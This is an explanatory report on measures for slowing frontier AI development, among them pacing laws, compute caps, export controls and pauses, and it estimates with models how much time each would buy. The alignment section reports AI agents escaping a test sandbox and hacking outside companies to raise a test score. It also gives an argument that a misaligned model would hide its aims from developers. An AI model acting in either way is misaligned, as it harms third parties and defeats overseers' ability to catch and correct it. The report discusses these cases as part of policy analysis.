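# Slowing frontier AI without a worldwide halt: the measures available and how much time they buy

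## Why people look for ways to slow AI short of a worldwide halt

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of their time. Frontier developers, the companies and state programs that build these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. During 2026, many leaders and employees of the American companies began to argue in public that capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to control the results. The most complete remedy would be a halt in every country at once, but many of those who want one doubt that governments will agree to it in time. Much of the practical debate therefore concerns smaller measures meant to buy time, such as a pause in one country, a licensing requirement, a cap on chips, an export ban or a refused permit for a data center. It is still unclear how much time each would buy.

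### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need compute, algorithms, skilled people and the money to pay for them. Compute means either the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models, or the number of calculations performed. Algorithms are the methods developers use, and better ones get more capability out of the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The people who invent those methods are scarce, though AI now does part of their work.

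These inputs differ in how easily an outsider can see and count them. A handful of firms design the best chips, a handful of factories make them, and a large data center draws as much electricity as a power plant produces. But a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a few files. This difference is the main reason so many proposals target chips.

Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model for its users. A limit on training lets developers keep selling existing products, while a limit on inference reduces the income that pays for the next round of training. Some rules would use this distinction, for instance by requiring a developer to devote 80 percent of its compute to serving customers and 20 percent to research and development.

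### Why alignment takes time

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend, even when nobody can check. A model's behavior comes from training, not from code that engineers write line by line, and a model that behaves well in tests may still behave differently when the stakes are high.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, why developers can't simply fix such faults as they appear. Kokotajlo answered mainly that the worst faults,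 unlike this one, may stay hidden, because a capable model with the wrong aims has reason to conceal them until concealment no longer matters. Developers may also have to stop several times and restart training with a different design, and safe methods may need longer training runs. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish this work in a decade, but thinks a few years might be enough if trustworthy human-level AIs did most of it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

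Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has made a rough estimate of when delay is still worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith takes the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI to be 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, but perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, counts only the interests of people now alive and arrives at a delay of a few years at most. Both allow for short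 delays, and the first extra year probably matters more than the tenth, since researchers will make the easiest safety improvements first.

### What a worldwide halt would require

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes in detail what worldwide restraint would require. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a long slowdown with pauses, which is less restrictive than a permanent stop. But a stop would need much the same arrangements, because each side would want proof that the other had stopped.

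*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how this would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then track down existing chips through sales records and by looking for the large sites that house them, which the planners think would find 98.5 percent. All these chips go into licensed data centers, where inspectors from the other country and monitoring devices can check what is running. The devices do not exist yet and would take one to two years to get ready. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. The planners estimate that a cheater who had hidden the remaining 1.5 percent of chips would need more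 than a decade to reach a runaway cycle of AIs building better AIs.

The plan would be inexpensive for an industry of this size. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more. Politics and time make the plan look out of reach. The people who proposed it gave it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, the two years needed for the devices would use up nearly all the time available, and that doesn't count the time to negotiate a treaty and move the chips.

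Carlsmith adds difficulties that would remain even if governments were willing to cooperate. One country can watch another's data centers far more easily than its research into algorithms, and the surveillance needed to monitor such research everywhere is frightening in itself. An international body that decides when development may resume would have to read each side's most valuable secrets, and neither side would trust staff from the other. Agreements also end, as the START nuclear treaties did after a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling compute, so the main doubt is whether such a coalition will form.

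### The politics at the end of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing AI development by rule or agreement, without necessarily stopping it. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

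The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 names on the letter the day after publication (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. In an early tally, 546 signers worked at Anthropic, close to a tenth of its staff, compared with about 3 percent of OpenAI's staff and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees did not sign, but Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist did, and both companies endorsed the text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was far too mild. Soares wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

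The company heads went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A second essay in November added a plan for legislation. On December 2, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

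David Sacks, a technology investor and former official in President Trump's administration, responded in September that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also put competition with China first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to the proposal coming from Anthropic, which was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That objection is a reason to let someone else set the pace, but hardly a reason to keep racing. The financial stakes extend beyond Anthropic, since Axios estimates that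 about 40 percent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Trump rejected the September call. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described him as seeing AI as a contest with China and wanting as little regulation as possible, and described Congress as too divided to act. Since then the White House has signed an accord with the companies, but its commitments are voluntary. Congress may change more than the White House, because Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*) and Senator Bernie Sanders already wants a compulsory pause.

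British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published an appeal on November 30 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants such principles in place internationally before Britain passes a law of its own. China has taken its own approach to AI rules, and in September Berkowitz saw nothing there like the American executives' change of heart. But on November 3 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, and the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an explosion in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. None of the three governments has committed to slowing frontier development.

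### Restraint by one actor and by several

Carlsmith separates what one actor can do alone from what several can do together. An actor with a lead can "burn" it by slowing down and using the extra time for safety work without falling behind. This needs nobody else's consent, but it provides only as much time as the follower needs to catch up. An actor can also drop out of the race and accept second place, perhaps while publishing safety research for everyone to use, but the others then continue with the same dangers.

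Collective restraint means that several actors slow down because of an agreement or an authority over them. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this inside one country, where a government can bind all companies at once and can approve or refuse their projects without building any AI itself, much as aviation regulators certify planes. No such authority exists over countries. A national pacing law is therefore collective restraint among the companies it covers, but it uses up any lead they have over companies in other countries. Amodei acknowledges this limit in his essay, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China's. If they slow down more, he writes, Chinese projects will overtake them.

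Commentators often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that the situation need not be a prisoner's dilemma. For example, country A might see a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if country B does, because A trusts its own safety work more. If neither rushes, A might put the chance at 10 percent and expect the world that follows to be somewhere between the one A would shape and the one B would shape.

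Carlsmith puts no values on the surviving worlds, but some invented ones make the logic easy to follow. Let A value a world of its own making at 100, a world of B's making at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0. If both rush, let each have an even chance of being first. A's expected results are then:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
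| **A rushes** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 16 = 33 |

A does best by matching B, since rushing gives A 33 rather than 16 if B rushes, and holding back gives A 63 rather than 50 if B holds back. If the same is true for B, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Publicly predicting that the other side will surely cheat can therefore cause a race.

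The result depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose A thinks a world made by B is worth only 5, barely better than extinction. The shared world, halfway between A's and B's, is then worth 52.5 and mutual restraint about 47, so A does better by rushing even when B holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The same happens with the original values if going slowly reduces the extinction risk only to 30 percent. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Sacks is about these two quantities, how bad a Chinese victory would be and how much safety the extra time would add. Carlsmith also considers a player who does not believe in the danger at all, and who therefore rushes whatever the others do and sees no reason to sign an agreement.

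### The measures in outline

The measures below need fewer participants than Plan A. Most of them work on compute, or on the money that buys it.

| Measure | Input it cuts | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or pacing rule in one country | Compute and staff time for training and research | One national government, or its developers together |
| Licensing or approval | Training runs, or income from new models | A national legislature and regulator |
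| Compute caps among allies | Chips and training compute | Several governments, including those that host chipmakers |
| Export controls and protection of secrets | A rival's chips and its access to the leader's methods | The United States, its chipmaking allies and the developers |
| Liability | Money, through damages and insurance | Courts, legislatures and people who sue |
| Limits on data centers | Electricity, land and so compute | Local and state authorities, utilities |
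| Limits on the use of AI | Income and investment | Legislatures, regulators and large customers |

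## How much a cut in compute slows AI progress

Most of these measures would leave developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had. It is hard to say how much this would slow progress, because compute contributes to progress in two ways. Developers use some of it to train the models they release. They use more of it on experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test whether a new method works, and these lead to better algorithms for later training runs.

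Researchers combine the two effects in a measure called effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer trains with the same number of calculations as last year but its algorithms are twice as efficient, its effective compute has doubled.

### From lost compute to lost months

Suppose a developer's compute doubles every D months and some measure removes a fraction f of it. If growth then continues at the old rate, the developer reaches any given level of compute later by

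delay = D × log2(1/(1 − f)).

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to replace the lost compute. If the doubling time D is six months, losing half the compute causes a delay of one doubling, or 6 months, and losing 20 percent causes a delay of about a third of a doubling, or 1.9 months.

The right value of D depends on whose compute the measure cuts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips across the industry had doubled every nine months since 2024. A November entry in its *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in capacity at 2.6 times, nearly the same rate. Frontier developers' compute has grown faster. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months, and expected about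 the same growth in 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the compute used in the largest training runs of language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months.

| Compute measured | Doubling time (months) | Delay if 20% is lost | Delay if 50% is lost | Delay if 90% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5.2 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 17 |
| OpenAI's total | 6 | 1.9 | 6 | 20 |
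| New AI chips worldwide | 9 | 2.9 | 9 | 30 |

Losing a given percentage of compute delays developers longer when compute is growing slowly, because they need more time to replace it. A rule that slows the growth itself causes a delay that increases over time. If a developer's compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six, the developer is six months behind after one year and 12 months behind after two.

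The value of f should be based on frontier developers' compute rather than a country's total. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other products. If a country lost 20 percent of its chips, its frontier developers could outbid those other users and might lose very little compute, though they would pay more for it.

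### From compute to capability

A cut in compute delays capability by less than it delays compute if algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, though the 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. At OpenAI's fourfold annual growth in compute, a developer that lost half its chips would be six months behind in compute. With the tenfold gain included, effective compute grows 40-fold a year and doubles every 2.3 months, so the developer would be 2.3 months behind in capability if its algorithms kept improving as before.

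But algorithms would also improve more slowly, because researchers would have half as much compute for experiments, and the shortfall would accumulate each month. If algorithmic progress depended only on experiments, the delay in capability would eventually grow from 2.3 months toward six. If researchers could replace some experiments with careful thought, the delay would level off somewhere between those two figures.

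Developers also have some choice about where the shortage falls. They can serve fewer customers and protect research, or drop a forbidden project and give its chips to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but reinforcement learning on other models increased enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall. This was one week at one company, but it suggests that banning a particular use of compute is a far smaller cut than limiting the total.

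### A tenfold cut during takeoff

The delay may matter most during takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project models this period mathematically in its AI Futures Model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) dates the start of takeoff from when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

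A 2026 calculation with a modified version of the model compares two companies that reach this point with equally capable AI. One keeps its research compute at the current size, while the other loses nine-tenths of it and stays at the lower level. The cut applies equally to experiments, final training runs and the chips that run AI researchers. The company with less compute takes about six times as long to get through takeoff, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

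The derivation uses three quantities. T is the speed at which the company trains, in operations per year. S is software efficiency, the effective compute that each operation yields. E is the effective compute accumulated in the company's best model, and stands for its capability. Each year the company adds T × S to E, so its rate of progress is

g = T × S / E.

A tenfold cut in T therefore cuts g tenfold on the first day. The rate then recovers partway, because S keeps rising. With T constant, the equation implies

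growth rate of g = s − g,

where s is the growth rate of S. Progress speeds up whenever it is slower than software improvement, and it settles where the two are equal. On a fixed set of chips, capability ends up growing only as fast as the software improves.

The remaining step is to find how much more slowly software improves after the cut. The model sets s = R / S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The cut reduces R by some factor r, which is less than ten because research with a tenth of the experiments is still more than a tenth as productive. There is an indirect loss too. To match the other company's capability with a tenth of the training speed, the company with less compute needs better software, and must find harder ideas to get it. How much better follows from g = s, which can be rewritten as S = s × E / T. If progress is N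 times slower and T is ten times smaller, then reaching the same E takes software 10/N times as efficient. The total slowdown is therefore

N = r × (10/N)^β,

which gives

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If ideas never get harder to find, β is zero and N equals r, so the slowdown is just the loss of research effort. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, N approaches 10, because better software can no longer make up for the missing chips. The AI Futures Model assumes, based on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, that ten times as much compute for experiments currently gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. With r at 2.5, the slowdown is a factor of 5 if β is 1 and 6.3 if β is 2.

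Earlier models of takeoff treat compute as a stock, multiplying all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current software. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but not when it is suddenly cut, say by a factor of ten. If the modeler divides the stock by ten, the slowdown is exaggerated, because the company's best AI becomes much less capable overnight even though the company still has it. If the modeler cuts only future additions to the stock, each new algorithm is treated as if it also improved training done years ago. Capability then keeps rising at about the speed of software progress, and the cut seems to slow it by only half or less. In reality, a company has to use compute to turn a new algorithm into a better AI, and after the cut it has a tenth as much to use.

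The flow version simplifies by treating all AI progress as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which would hurt the company with less compute much more, so a real cut would probably buy somewhat more time than the model suggests. The estimate is slightly lower for an earlier cut, at about 5 if the cut comes two years before software engineering is automated. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

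Both companies in this comparison have stopped adding chips, so the sixfold slowdown doesn't include any delay from the freeze itself. Other runs of the model estimate that delay, using settings that put automated software engineering in 2030 without a freeze. Ending all growth in compute for training and experiments at the start of 2027 postpones it to 2039. Ending growth at the start of 2029 postpones it by only about a year, because the company adds chips for two more years and the lack of further chips takes time to slow progress. The later freeze still lengthens the time from automated software engineering to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four. For measures that stop growth, a two-year difference in the start date can matter more than almost any other detail of the rule.

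### Slower growth instead of a cut

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers a milder case, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR for the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50 percent reliability. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

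Their model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, and makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute used for experiments. As in the takeoff model, ideas may get harder to find. When compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithms soon settle into improving at a fixed multiple of that growth rate. Slower growth in compute then slows training and algorithms in the same proportion. Since both compute and the time horizon had grown at constant rates, the authors infer that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. It follows that

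future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If compute grows at half its previous rate, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the relation between compute and horizon on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation in horizon, and 95 percent after a correction for inefficient combinations of model size and data. The fit flattened slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive because they tested only two families.

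The forecast uses a reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, based on tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and extends it with the company's own spending projections. Under those projections, compute grows near its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. As a result, the forecast date for AI that completes one-month tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the years of slow growth. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

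The calendar dates already look too late. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four months, while a colleague estimated 4.5. Some of the change from earlier estimates came from a new version of METR's test. But OpenAI's compute was still growing about fourfold a year, as before, and if horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, it could not have sped up so much. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The estimated four-year delay probably still shows that less compute slows progress, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much.

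### How far algorithms depend on compute

In the main version of the time-horizon model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, with no role for human or AI researchers. This rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add human researchers to the model in an appendix. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the main version.

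AI labor is growing much faster than that. Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about every month. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, although OpenAI had much more compute by then.

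Not all of this labor is equivalent to a researcher's. People at OpenAI still chose the questions and judged the results, agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI also expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The labor that the model leaves out is now large, but OpenAI's figures do not show whether it can replace experiments.

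Economists who work on AI disagree about whether more research labor can make up for less compute. If labor and compute are substitutes, a large enough team of AI researchers can compensate for scarce experiments by designing and choosing them better. If they are complements, the extra researchers wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with data from AI developers and got opposite answers from two reasonable specifications. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labor and compute are easier to substitute in AI research than in most industries, and that there is a good chance compute does not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages.

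The assumption is therefore much safer for 2027 than for 2033, by which time AI may have automated the research entirely. If the assumption fails, slower growth in compute might do little to stop AI systems from improving themselves on the chips they already have. A cut in existing compute would still slow them, because they also run on those chips.

Evidence about past innovations points to a weaker dependence on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training phase of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced each. About half would still have been possible if regulators had capped researchers at the total compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. About half would also have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, the Nvidia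 chip that serves as a common unit of computing power. Nine of the 36 needed almost no calculations to develop, because they were quicker ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimates leave out the compute used for failed experiments, later full-scale tests, the secret methods of the leading American developers and everything done after the main training phase. However, researchers with little compute would use it more carefully than these researchers did. The total number of calculations required is also rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow algorithmic progress, but it would also allow at most a tenth of the hardware that frontier developers used for training in 2025.

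A more serious problem is that Barnett's count weights every innovation equally. Epoch AI combined three innovations that work at any scale and got the same performance with about 3.5 times less compute. Innovations that depend on scale can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only to developers with enough compute to use them.

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the clearest example of an idea that took little compute to find but needs a lot to deliver most of its benefit. By Barnett's count, its inventors needed only one machine with eight chips. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was about 6 times more efficient than an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times more efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolated to runs near the 2025 frontier, the gain exceeds 20,000 times, though this stretches the data across five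 orders of magnitude. Under a strict cap, the inventors could still have developed the Transformer, but nobody could have got most of the benefit. If many good ideas are like this, a cap limits AI capabilities more than it limits what researchers discover, and whoever gets the chips later can use those discoveries.

### A slowdown that may come anyway

Some of the delay credited to a restriction might have happened without it. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands within about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Investors will probably finance a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding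 on the next, rather than commit a thousand times more money in one step.

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a system and releasing a model from it. If the trend simply continued, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The effect might be half as large, and developers can keep it from affecting training for a year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Government money or faster construction could shorten lead times, while lost permits could lengthen them.

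Growth in computing capacity has slowed across the AI industry, but so far hardly at all at the frontier. Industry-wide, new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's total has grown even faster. Frontier developers have outgrown the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production, unless AI speeds up the economy.

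If growth in compute slows near the end of the decade, a limit on that growth would add less delay. A one-time loss of compute would cause a longer delay. For example, if compute doubled every 12 months by then, losing half of it would set a developer back a year instead of six months.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference between the estimates comes from what happens to compute after the cut. If a developer loses nine-tenths of its chips but can start buying again at once and double its compute every six months, the simple formula gives a delay of about 20 months. If it has to stay at a tenth of its former size, the delay keeps growing. In the AI Futures Model, a takeoff that would have lasted one year on the full supply of chips would then last six. The time-horizon model predicts an even greater slowdown when compute stops growing, with the growth rate of the horizon gradually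 falling toward zero. Destroying or confiscating chips therefore delays progress by months if the developer can replace them, and by years if an authority can keep the total down.

Disagreement about algorithms accounts for much of the remaining difference between the estimates. Whitfill and colleagues' main model makes algorithmic progress depend entirely on experiments. The AI Futures Model gives experiments a smaller but still large role, which grows as AI takes over the coding. Barnett's list shows how many ideas survive a cap but doesn't measure how much capability they add, so it can't be converted into months. For a deep and lasting cut, the evidence favors the middle position, that developers keep finding ideas but turn them into capable models much more slowly. For cuts of 20 or 30 percent, the models add little to the simple formula, and the likely delay is a few months at most.

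Even those months are gained only if developers don't make up the lost time after the restriction ends. They could do so by using the chips and ideas that accumulated during it, which are called an overhang.

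## Whether lost time is made up when a restriction ends

Suppose a developer stops enlarging its training runs for a year and then starts again. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, compares two simple scenarios for what happens next. In one, progress resumes at its old rate and the developer stays a year behind where it would have been. In the other, the developer soon catches up almost completely. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two but doesn't know where.

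Whether lost time is made up also determines how much of its lead a developer loses by pausing. If progress resumes at the old rate, a leader that pauses for a year permanently loses a year of its lead. If progress instead jumps to near where it would have been without the pause, the leader recovers most of its lead, but the pause has delayed AI development very little.

### Chips, ideas and the way a rule ends

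A rule that limits only training lets factories keep making chips, which can serve customers while the rule lasts and switch to training the day it ends. Measures that make chips scarcer or more expensive don't create this kind of stockpile, and AI Impacts thinks the worry about overhang clearly doesn't apply to them.

A cap on training could also leave developers with several years of ideas that nobody has yet used at full scale, which is where methods like the Transformer bring most of their benefit. Developers would still need practice, since a training run of 10^28 operations goes better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier. And AI Impacts doubts that researchers kept from large runs would improve algorithms any faster than they do now.

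*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs. In this model, if powerful AI is close, pausing only software work while chips keep improving can make the later takeoff much faster, because developers can then run more AI systems as researchers from the start.

The overhang matters only once the rule ends, so a lot depends on how that happens. A law may expire on a fixed date, a court may strike it down, or a legislature may repeal it in alarm at a rival's breakthrough. Any of these would release the whole overhang at once. AI Impacts suggests that lawmakers plan what comes after a ceiling, perhaps by raising it gradually.

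### Repeating the same path with fewer chips

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a single AI lab to show what a lab could do with an overhang besides catching up. The model covers the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and the lab uses half of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Research speeds up with the square root of the compute devoted to it and as the lab's own models improve.

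Now let the lab begin a year late while its compute keeps growing. It has four times as many chips as it would have had at the same stage of the original schedule. To do the same research it needs the same number of chips as before, which is now a quarter of the old share. For a delay of τ months,

research share needed = ½ × 2^(−τ/6),

so after 12 months it is one eighth. The lab then reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late, and seven-eighths of its compute is free for other work.

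In the safest version, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then gives safety everything that capability research doesn't need. Safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 87.5 percent, but safety knowledge grows only about 2.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and that some learning happens without dedicated compute. Even so, the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, falls from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. In another version, the lab waits 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

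The calculation of the shares requires only that compute keeps growing. The risk figures are much less certain. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match judgments by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the danger. The results also depend on the assumption that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones.

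The lab must also keep capability research at one eighth of its compute for 18 months after the pause, which a lab in a commercial race is unlikely to do unless a rule requires it. If it goes back to one half, it gets through takeoff in 11.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months. The first advance after the pause still comes a year late, and Gan allows only a year's delay before a rival overtakes the lab, though the rival appears only in companion papers.

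Catching up also shortens the most dangerous period, the final months in which the lab covers the upper half of the capability range. This period lasts 2.9 months at full speed and, according to Gan's equations, 2.1 months after the pause.

### A pause that teaches nothing

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down seems bound to do harm. Part of the danger is state risk, which comes from having an AI model of a given capability in the world and adds up month by month. The rest is transition risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. In Gan's model, an advance carries the same transition risk whether it takes a week or a year. Slowing a lab therefore adds months of state risk without reducing transition risk. In one example, capping capability research at 7.7 percent of compute stretches takeoff to 30 months and, if safety research is useless, raises the chance of catastrophe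 by 5.4 percentage points.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent, because the lab has more compute when the pause ends (the overhang) and moves faster through the levels where state risk is high. Gan adds up the monthly risks into a total, H, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. Waiting a year with the first model adds only 0.028 to H, because that model is not very dangerous. The faster progress afterward removes 0.201, so H falls by 0.173 overall.

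If a pause starts later, the lab waits with a more dangerous model, while the benefit of moving faster afterward changes much less. The two effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. By then the lab has covered only about a third of the capability range, but by Gan's formulas its model is nearly ten times as dangerous per month as the first. A pause that began at month 16 would raise the chance of catastrophe to about 89 percent. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 30.

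The result rests on an assumption about speed and danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the monthly transition risk rise with the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. Faster progress also means fewer months, so without any change in policy the total transition risk over a given stretch is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, speed doesn't affect the total danger, but if ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles it. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the early pause stops helping when ζ reaches about 1.6, the value at which doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly danger of advancing.

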